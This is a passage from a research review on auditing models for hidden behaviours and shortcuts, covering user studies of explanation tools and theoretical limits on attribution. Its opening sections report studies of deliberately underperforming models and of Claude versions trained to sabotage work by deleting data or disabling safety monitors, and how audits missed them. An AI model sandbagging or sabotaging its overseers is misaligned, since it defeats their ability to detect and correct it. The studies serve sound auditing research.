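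A low success rate can also mean that there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed, and the paper's method, which fine-tunes a limited number of parameters to bring out hidden behaviour, worked on all seven. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their larger models showed the planted behaviour more than the original Llama did, but that is a weaker requirement.

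### Audits with human investigators

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether human auditors could identify models that deliberately underperform. The game had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the auditors could not identify the underperforming models from inputs and outputs alone. Several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming. The researchers warn that these later results are not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked in a blind audit.

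In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or disabling safety monitors, and added two versions without this training. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher had two hours to examine them. The researcher classified all five models correctly, while the tester's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

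The tester had found the evidence for the other two. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, and some conversations contained explicit statements of intent. But the tester lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into one report, partly because all five models often misbehaved in other ways. The researcher found it again by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

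This was still an easy test. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour from an audit, and the researcher knew the task was to determine whether each model was a saboteur. Even so, the researcher missed some evidence. When prompted with only "The next time I'm deployed", without the usual assistant role, one of the saboteurs went on to state its plan to sabotage Anthropic.

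## What people conclude from the tools' output in user studies

A heatmap or a group of images exposes a shortcut only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Several teams have tested whether people do this by showing them the tools' output and recording their conclusions. Participants usually recognised a large, visible cue when they also saw the errors it caused. They were much less likely to reject a model that relied on a shortcut if its predictions looked right. Their own descriptions of a model's failures were often wrong, even when the descriptions fitted the images well.

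### The wolf and husky experiment

The best-known demonstration is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

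The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. The classifier was correct on eight and misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same predictions with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

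This is a large change, but the cue was easy to find because snow fills much of the picture and is easy to name. Both errors also pointed to snow, which helps to explain why 12 students suggested it without any tool, though they suggested other patterns too. An auditor whose test photographs all followed the same pattern as the training data would not have seen those two errors.

The design also makes the effect of the explanations hard to isolate. The same students answered before and after seeing them, so some may have changed their minds just because they had a second look. Nobody saw explanations from a model without the shortcut, so we don't know how many students would have said the classifier relied on snow when it didn't.

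Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test with better controls in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They gave each heatmap method to a different group of about 30 online workers, who studied a wolf-and-husky classifier's predictions and then tried to predict its answers on new photographs without heatmaps. By the last of three sessions, people who had never seen heatmaps were right 62.9% of the time, and people who had trained with Grad-CAM were right 84.1%. Another group trained with pictures that highlighted whatever was conspicuous, regardless of the classifier, and scored 61.4%, so Grad-CAM's benefit came from what it showed about the classifier.

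Colin and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary failures, using photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. A classifier had got half of the photographs they used wrong. This time, none of the six heatmap methods improved people's predictions overall. So heatmaps can help non-experts learn that a classifier uses the background, but this is little evidence that they help with failures that have no such simple cause.

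Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people on a natural shortcut in text. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism relied partly on message headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0% on ordinary test data but only 57.3% on religious websites. A version trained without many of those words scored 88.6% and 69.0% on the same two tests, so anyone choosing by ordinary test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Online workers who compared the two classifiers' explanations were good at choosing the better one.

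In a further experiment, workers marked words in the explanations that they thought the classifier should not use. Three rounds took less than 11 minutes in total, on average, and produced classifiers that did much better on the websites. The workers largely agreed on what to remove, and 174 of the roughly 200 words removed were each chosen by at least half of the workers. This is encouraging, because nobody had given them a list of bad words. But it is fairly obvious that an email header has nothing to do with religion, and choosing the better of two classifiers is easier than deciding whether a single one is sound.

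### When the predictions look right

A shortcut model gives mostly correct answers while the cue is present, so its predictions may not make people suspicious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

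The median rating with gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps was 4 for a clean model and 2 for a model that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both models. Most participants said that the shortcut model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the shortcut model.

Participants rejected other faulty models much more firmly. A model trained on partly mislabelled data got medians of 1, 2 and 1. Participants also rejected a model whose top layer had random weights, and one that was classifying breeds absent from its training data. In each case they mostly judged the model by its wrong predictions and paid little attention to the heatmaps. Judging by wrong predictions works for a model that makes obvious mistakes, but not for a shortcut model tested on data that contain the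 cue.

The researchers caution that participants may have relied on the predictions because many people can recognise dog breeds. Someone who can't judge the predictions might pay more attention to the heatmaps. But someone who can't read a hand X-ray also may not know which part of it a good heatmap should highlight.

The study compared three heatmap methods with one another but not with predictions alone, so it can't show how much the heatmaps contributed to the low ratings.

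### Telling participants about possible cues

Adebayo and colleagues included that comparison in the user study accompanying their 2022 experiments. They recruited 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and about a quarter had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants saw dog-breed classifiers' predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated the classifiers on the same five-point scale. The table shows the median ratings.

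| Shown with the predictions | Clean model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Clean model, told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about the cues gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 without one. The paper reports these differences as statistically significant, so the explanations had some effect. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an auditor who is undecided about a model does not prevent its use.

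The lower rating also doesn't always mean that people detected something. With training-example rankings, uninformed participants gave the clean model a 3 as well, so the rankings seem to have made them more doubtful about models in general. With heatmaps and concept scores, the ratings of the two models did differ, but only by one point.

Among the participants who knew about the possible cues, only those with concept scores clearly rejected the shortcut model, giving it a median rating of 2. This is probably because a person who has been warned about a tag can look for "tag" in the list of scores. A heatmap takes more interpretation, and the warning did not change the median ratings of people who used one.

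Even the result for concept scores is weaker than it looks, because the warning also lowered the median for the clean model, from 4 to 3. The gap between the models was therefore one point in both the warned and unwarned groups, and some of the rejection may reflect general suspicion. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this because they can hide changes in how many people chose each rating.

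A deployment rating also combines two judgements, whether the model relies on a cue and whether that matters. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 could therefore come from someone who missed the tag, or from someone who noticed it but thought the model was accurate enough anyway. An audit would need a better tool in the first case and better instructions in the second.

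### Asking about one attribute at a time

Sixt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. Their pictures showed two invented animals made of blocks, which differed in leg position. When leg position was ambiguous, one animal was more often red and the other more often blue, so a model could improve its score by using colour. The shape of the blocks also correlated with the animal but added no information in the ambiguous pictures. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the animal.

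To find out what the model had learned, the researchers changed one attribute at a time. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of the predictions, colour 7.1% and block shape 3.9%. These are much weaker shortcuts than the ones Adebayo and colleagues planted.

In the main study, 240 people each used one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by how certain the model was of each animal. The second showed counterfactual images, in which a picture gradually changes as the model's output moves from one animal to the other. The third highlighted regions of example pictures to show concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people with valid responses, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

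| Display | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted predictions | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 |
| Extracted concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

The counterfactual images made the colour shortcut much easier to find, but about 21% of the people who used them wrongly thought the background mattered, compared with 4% of those who saw a grid of pictures sorted by the model's prediction. The counterfactual images changed the background very slightly, and some participants took this as evidence that it mattered. The overall difference between the two displays was not statistically significant, so the grid, which takes almost no effort to make, did about as well as the more sophisticated counterfactual images.

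In the experiment by Sixt and colleagues, people did worse than guessing on every attribute when they used the extracted concepts. This tool was quite different from the one in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, where concept scores worked best. That study used concepts that a person had chosen and named, whereas Sixt's participants had to work out what each concept meant from highlighted regions. These regions often covered the whole animal, so participants couldn't tell whether its colour or its shape was important.

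Many participants' written answers suggest that they also wrongly expected a correct hypothesis to fit every picture. When they saw blue animals of both kinds, they ruled out colour, and most people who reasoned this way missed the shortcut. Natural shortcuts are rarely perfect correlations, so auditors who reason like this would miss many of them.

The questions also named each attribute, including colour, so participants didn't have to think of colour themselves. Even the 82.3% therefore doesn't measure how often people would detect an unknown cue.

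### Plausible descriptions and correct ones

Users of a slice finder see a group of images on which the model does badly and have to describe what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these descriptions are true. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs from COCO and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they also made groups of randomly chosen errors.

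Because the model's errors arose naturally rather than being planted, the researchers had no list of its real failures and could not calculate a miss rate. They could still check each description a participant wrote.

Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning or computer vision took part. Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 images and, for each group, wrote a hypothesis about where the model underperforms, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three students described each group, for a total of 180 hypotheses.

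To test a hypothesis, the researchers searched for up to 40 photographs that matched it. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of photographs of the same object. They found enough matching photographs (at least 15) to test 136 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Standard error (percentage points) |
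|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 |

Domino was clearly better than random errors, while PlaneSpot's advantage could be due to chance. This is the best evidence that a slice finder can help people describe real failures. But about a quarter of the testable hypotheses were wrong even with Domino, and half were wrong with PlaneSpot. Across all three sources, 70 hypotheses were correct, which is 51% of the 136 testable ones and 39% of all 180. The 44 untestable hypotheses may be true, but a developer would have trouble confirming them before acting on them.

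PlaneSpot found somewhat more planted slices in photographs than Domino did when Plumb and colleagues scored the groups automatically. Domino did better in the study where people had to describe the groups. The two studies measured different things and neither difference is well established, but a good automatic score doesn't guarantee that people will understand the output.

The students also marked which of the 20 images matched their hypothesis. On average they marked about 13 for Domino and PlaneSpot and about 9 for random errors, and they found the tools' groups easier to describe. Yet for the two tools, the number of matching images was nearly uncorrelated (0.06) with whether the hypothesis was correct. Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all the tools' testable hypotheses.

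This is probably because a slice finder may return only the errors from a subgroup that the model mostly gets right. A description can then fit every image in the group and still be wrong about where the model fails. Plumb and colleagues avoid scoring groups by their error rate for the same reason. Johnson and colleagues advise against treating a group as useful if people can find a description that fits most of its images, as some earlier papers did.

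Conclusions also depended on who looked at the images. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. This disagreement could be useful to a team that collects several hypotheses for each group and tests them all. An auditor working alone would have only one hypothesis and might not realise that others also fit the images.

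Checking a hypothesis is also difficult because the choice of photographs can bias the result. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find matching photographs, and CLIP tends to favour clear, typical views. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the photographs CLIP ranked highest for "broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. To allow for this, the researchers compared each matching sample with another CLIP-selected sample. Their main findings held under two alternative procedures.

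Even a correct hypothesis about where a model fails does not identify a shortcut. If a model does badly at recognizing broccoli on pizza, the cause could be that the pieces are small or partly hidden, or that the model relies on a cue that pizzas lack.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Hospital clinicians who see a model's explanation are usually diagnosing a patient rather than auditing the model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model in this situation, using 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

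The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They diagnosed two patients without help and were 73.0% accurate (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). They then saw six patients with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

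| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it. Heatmaps reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have slightly increased the harm, made no difference, or recovered more than half of the loss. The study rules out that heatmaps fully protect clinicians from a biased model, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

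The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age. Its heatmap highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain this, since they surely knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

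The clinicians may have ignored the heatmap, or noticed that it looked odd and trusted the prediction anyway. The reported results can't distinguish these possibilities because they measure diagnoses, not what clinicians believed about the model. This matters in practice because the US Food and Drug Administration has called for developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

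Each of these clinicians saw only three predictions from a biased model, mixed with three from a standard one. An auditor who looked at 50 heatmaps from the age model in a row would have a much better chance of noticing that they all highlighted bone.

Explanations also add little in some tests of ordinary medical models. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The further gain with heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

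One of the eight is a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations as highly understandable and trustworthy. Such ratings are weak evidence that an explanation helps people find shortcuts. Johnson's students also found the slice finders' groups easier to describe, but many of their descriptions were wrong.

### Expertise, stakes, time and new data

These studies can't be ranked on a single scale because they differ in tool, cue, question and participants. Online workers did well with the snow cue while clinicians did badly with a heatmap of bones, which suggests that expertise alone matters less than how visible the cue is and what the person is trying to do.

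None of the studies tested a person like the radiologist on Oakden-Rayner's team, who knew the medicine, was looking for faults in the model and could study its errors. Johnson and colleagues note that people who know the data better may interpret slices differently from students.

Participants lost little or nothing by making mistakes. The quality testers worked for an imaginary company, and the clinicians' answers did not affect any patient's care. Sixt and colleagues paid a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer, which gave people some reason to be careful. A professional auditor with more to lose might look harder, although an auditor under pressure to approve a product might not.

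Most participants also worked quickly. Colin's online workers took about 5 to 8 minutes in all. Johnson's students took 30 to 55 minutes for 12 groups, or less than five minutes per group, including instructions. An auditor could spend days on one model, so these results probably understate what a careful person could do with the same output.

The most important limitation may be that participants could not test their ideas on new data. The students who suspected that the classifier relied on snow couldn't test it on the same husky in a snowy field and on grass. Colin and colleagues used new photographs only to score their participants' predictions. Several of Johnson's students asked to see more images, and one wanted to retrieve others to check a hypothesis.

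Such tests would have exposed many of the false hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that tools should retrieve counterexamples, because people tend to look for images that support what they already believe. But testing doesn't help a user who never thinks of the right cue.

### Help from AI assistants

Some methods from 2026 use language models to do part of the user's work. Bolaños and colleagues extract the audio segments that best explain a classifier's decisions and have several audio-language models describe them. A language model then picks out the recurring concepts. If a classifier had learned to associate applause with laughter, the user would see "laughter" in a list of concepts instead of having to listen to dozens of clips and work out what they share. The method automates the step on which Johnson's students often disagreed, but a person still has to decide which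 concepts are legitimate.

*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, also makes the descriptions easier to check. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. It gives each pattern a description, a category, a justification and a true-or-false rule that a computer can check on any text. An ambiguous description such as "short, informal reviews" might become "fewer than 20 words and at least one exclamation mark". Everyone who applies the rule gets the same set of texts, which avoids the retrieval problem that Johnson and colleagues faced. The rule can still match the description poorly, and the method misses any pattern that the language model doesn't propose.

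These methods could also worsen the problem of plausible descriptions, since a language model can write a convincing account of almost any group of examples. To find out whether they help, researchers would have to compare people with and without an assistant, on both shortcut and clean models. The audit of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came somewhat closer to such a test. In it, a researcher worked from an automated tester's conversations, but she or he was the only participant and already knew what kind of fault to look for.

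## Theoretical limits on finding an unknown shortcut

Better tools, larger samples and more careful users would prevent many of the failures in these experiments. Other failures occur because the tool doesn't have enough information, and refining the tool can't fix that. Auditors can overcome most of these limits by naming the cue, running new inputs through the model or collecting different data. But they can't tell from the model and its data alone whether a cue is valid for the task.

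### What a heatmap score implies about the model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular heatmap methods can be no better than guessing at how a model responds when a feature changes. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the scores *φⱼ* of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image:

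Σ_*j* *φⱼ* = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

It is linear if the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each model.

To see the problem, suppose a model *f* has a single feature, which equals 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at *f*(1) − *f*(0). The table gives the outputs of three such models, each linear between the listed points.

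| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Falling | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All three models get a score of 1. But if the feature increases slightly above 1, the output stays the same in the flat model, goes up in the rising model and goes down in the falling one. Because of linearity, the same problem occurs in models with many features. If we add the same function of all the other pixels to each model, the three heatmaps are still identical.

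Now suppose an auditor has some rule for deciding from a heatmap whether small changes to the feature matter. The rule must treat the flat and rising models alike. If it answers "yes" with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* for the rising model and 1 − *p* for the flat one. The theorem generalises this to

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes", specificity is the chance of a correct "no", and both refer to the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the heatmap and answers "yes" 70% of the time does equally well, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

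The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the auditor is asking about, and that the possible models include piecewise linear functions like these three. Common neural networks can express such functions.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to spurious features. A model may not respond to the changes in question even if a hospital tag gets a high score, and it may respond to them even if the tag scores zero. This limit applies even when the auditor has already named the tag.

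### Worst cases and direct queries

The theorem is a worst-case result, and the models people train may be easier cases. It rules out a general guarantee, but a method it covers can still succeed on particular models. Integrated gradients, which the theorem covers, found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM classifiers of Bastings and colleagues.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. For other models, the right method depends on the question. The gradient is correct for very small changes, with slopes of 0, 1 and −2 for the three models above. But an auditor usually wants to know what happens when a tag is removed entirely. If 0 means "no tag", the score of 1 is correct for all three models, while the flat model's gradient of 0 would be misleading. When several features interact, the scores divide up their joint effects, so even the scores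 may be wrong.

Changing a feature and observing the model's output is safer than relying on an attribution method to predict the effect. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such direct queries can succeed where complete and linear attribution methods fail. However, the number of queries grows exponentially if the auditor has to try every combination of features. Ten features that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

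Knowing which cue to test helps an auditor a great deal. An auditor who suspects a hospital tag can treat it as one feature and paste it into a few hundred images, as Adebayo and colleagues did to verify their models. Without a suspected cue, the auditor would have to search through combinations of thousands of pixels. Real models probably don't require searching every combination, but there is no guarantee of that.

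### Rankings that change with retraining

A shortcut often predicts the label about as well as a valid feature does, and the two are then strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that this correlation makes rankings of features unstable. If two features carry similar information, the model from one training run may rely more on the first, and the model from another run may rely more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between runs, so a stable ranking has to misdescribe one of the models or report a tie.

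The proof was checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Feature rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it leaves equally useful features tied.

The result is about retraining, so it doesn't prevent an auditor from finding a shortcut in one fixed model. But the finding may not apply to the next version, even if the developer changes only the random seed. Averaging over 25 models doesn't help, because a tie between the tag and the anatomy doesn't show which one the deployed model uses.

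### Features that cancel noise

A model can also rely on a feature that says nothing about the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example. The label *z* is either 1 or −1, and the model receives two features:

*x*₁ = *z* + *η*
*x*₂ = *η*

where *η* is random noise. The second feature contains only noise, so on its own it can't predict the label better than chance. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*, so a model that gives the features weights of 1 and −1 is always right. If *z* is 1 and the noise is 3, the features are 4 and 3, and their difference is 1. A feature like *x*₂ is called a suppressor. In photographs, parts of the background may play this role by showing how bright the scene is, which lets a model correct for the lighting on an object.

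A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In a more general version, the noise in the two features has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*, and the best weights have the ratio

*w*₂ / *w*₁ = −*c* *s*₁ / *s*₂

When the correlation is 0.8 and the informative feature has three times as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the informative feature's. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many explanation methods and found that the gradient, SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME and counterfactuals all assign importance to the suppressor.

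These methods correctly detect that the model uses *x*₂. The mistake is to infer that *x*₂ predicts the label, and so must be a shortcut if it has no valid connection to the task. Using *x*₂ can still do harm, because if the noise in the two features stops matching after deployment, subtracting *x*₂ adds noise instead of removing it.

Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, Cov(*xⱼ*, *f*(*x*)). But Pattern can also give a high score to a shortcut the model ignores. Suppose a clean model diagnoses a disease from anatomy alone, and most patients with the disease have a hospital tag on their X-rays. The tag gets a high score because it correlates with the model's output.

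An auditor needs to show that the model responds to a cue and that the cue predicts the label. Editing the cue can show the first, and counting how often the cue and label occur together in the data can show the second. Valid features also pass both tests, so passing them doesn't identify a shortcut. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods which assign importance to suppressors, features that help the model but don't predict the label on their own, can't answer causal questions, including questions about confounding.

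### Suppressors in a heatmap benchmark

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, measured how suppressors affect heatmaps. They generated 64 by 64 pixel images containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks, so they knew which pixels carried information about the class. In the simplest of the four tasks, the shapes had fixed positions. In another, the shapes moved and rotated, and in a third, every image contained both shapes and the class depended on whether they had the same sign.

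Each task came with three backgrounds: independent random noise, smoothed noise, and real photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape gives information about the noise inside it. A network can use that outside pixel to subtract the noise, which makes the pixel a suppressor.

The researchers tested 16 explanation methods on up to three types of model for each task. They scored each heatmap partly by how far its importance would have to move across the image to match the informative pixels. In most cases, the heatmaps were worse when the background was smoothed noise than when it was independent noise. When the shapes moved, or when the class depended on both shapes, an edge filter that doesn't use the model did better on smoothed backgrounds than nearly all the methods.

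That comparison somewhat favours the edge filter, because a block stands out sharply against a smooth background. In three of the four tasks, the researchers also weighted the shapes less heavily against the smoothed noise than against the independent noise, so suppressors may not explain the whole drop.

The scoring also counts importance assigned to a suppressor as an error, even if the network uses the suppressor. The results therefore show that a person who reads "important" as "related to the label" would often be wrong, but not that the heatmaps misdescribed the networks. An auditor making that mistake could waste a lot of time on background regions that are not shortcuts.

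### Exceptions in the audit data

Slice finders avoid these problems because they start from the model's errors, but they need data in which the shortcut fails. If every collapsed lung in the audit data has a chest drain and no other X-ray does, a model that relies only on drains makes no errors, however many images there are.

The exceptions must also come from outside the training set. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* requires a separate validation set because deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. A network may memorise the few untreated patients it trained on and still miss new ones.

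If the shortcut fails in a fraction *q* of cases, the probability that *n* random examples include at least one exception is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

When *q* is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 examples has about a 63% chance of containing at least one exception. An auditor needs about 3,000 examples to raise this to 95%. One exception is rarely enough to reveal a pattern, and Delzer and Bender suspected that even their ten per class were too few. A sample of 10,000 examples contains ten exceptions on average, but has only a 54% chance of containing ten or more. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 15,700 examples.

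These exceptions will also be mixed with other errors. If the model misclassifies 3% of ordinary cases, 10,000 examples produce about 300 ordinary errors and at most about ten from the shortcut. Looking for data where the correlation is weaker is usually better. At a hospital where the shortcut fails in one case in five, 50 examples would contain ten exceptions on average.

The search can be difficult even with enough exceptions. If a dataset records 20 yes-or-no attributes and a slice can require, exclude or ignore each one, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible descriptions. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) studied a closely related problem, finding subgroups that are treated unfairly. It proved that searching a rich class of subgroups is as hard as a standard learning problem that nobody expects to solve efficiently in the worst case. *Distribution-Specific Auditing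 For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) found that a version of the problem remains hard even for normally distributed data, although an efficient method with guarantees exists for a narrower class of groups. These results are a reason to distrust a claim that no bad slice exists. They don't rule out a useful search, since the 2017 paper also notes that heuristics often solve such problems in practice.

### Why the model and data can't show which cue is valid

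More data of the same kind also can't show whether a cue is legitimate. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *ZIN* with pictures of digits whose shape and colour each usually match a binary label.

| Features that match the label | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly these shares. In the first, the shape determines the label with 75% reliability, and somebody then colours the picture to match the label 85% of the time, so shape is the valid feature and colour is the shortcut. In the second, the colour determines the label with 85% reliability, and somebody then chooses a shape that matches the label 75% of the time, so the roles are reversed.

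Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity exists for a general class of data. For any distribution that one process can produce, another process with different valid and spurious features can produce the same distribution.

Access to the trained model doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Training uses only the data and some random choices, so both processes lead to the same model. Any heatmap, slice or synthesised image computed from the model and data is also the same. A tool that reports colour as a shortcut is right under the first process and wrong under the second.

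*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a similar result for classifiers. In one case the correct answer follows shape, and in the other it follows colour. When shape and colour disagree in a picture, any classifier that is right about it in one case is wrong about it in the other. Its accuracies on these pictures in the two cases therefore add up to 1, whatever the training method.

Methods that seem to avoid shortcuts automatically must assume that certain features are valid. Lin and colleagues tested one such method, EIIL, on data where the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong answer. It scored 67.2% on the standard version of the task, where shape was valid and colour was the shortcut, but only 17.8% when the roles were reversed.

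*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a proposal for a purely statistical alternative, which treats every simple correlation between an input feature and the label as spurious. A computer can check this definition, but it would classify the word "excellent" in a film review as spurious, along with an actor's name. The paper contrasts it with a causal definition, which depends on what would happen to the label if somebody changed the feature. Applying the causal definition requires a model of how the data arose, which the data alone do not provide.

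### What different data and edited inputs add

Information about where the data came from can show whether shape or colour is the valid feature. In Lin and colleagues' example, the pictures come from two sources in equal numbers. If shape is valid, it matches the label 75% of the time in both sources, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. If colour is valid, it matches the label 85% of the time in both sources, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. A training method given the source of each picture scored 66.4% in the first case and 84.7% in the second. Lin and colleagues show that information such as time or location can replace known sources under certain conditions.

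However, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that if the shortcut behaves the same way in every source, the valid features can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. Their results also imply that a few very different sources can be more useful than many similar ones. In one of their settings, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/*γ*², where *γ* measures how much the shortcut varies between sources, so doubling *γ* cuts the data needed to a quarter.

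Doctors in most hospitals treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so an auditor could add data from 50 hospitals and still see a stable correlation between drains and collapsed lungs. X-rays taken before treatment would be much more informative than data from another hospital, because they show collapsed lungs without drains.

Zhou, Li and colleagues also identify a computational limit. Assuming a related problem is computationally hard, they construct cases where an exhaustive search can find the valid feature from a reasonable amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can. These are worst cases, and they identify other conditions under which efficient methods work well.

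Edited inputs are another source of information. Alavi analyses procedures that change a suspected shortcut, such as a background or watermark, while leaving the valid content alone. An automatic validator rejects edits that seem to have altered that content. If people check a sample of the accepted edits, the developer can bound the model's error on edited data. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, the bound is

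error on edited data ≤ ordinary error + *Γ* / (1 − *δ*)

where *Γ* is the highest rate at which any type of accepted edit changes the prediction, and *δ* is an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that damaged the valid content. With an ordinary error of 5%, a *Γ* of 3% and a *δ* of 10%, the bound is about 8.3%. It assumes that the validator is no more likely to accept valid edits of some inputs than of others.

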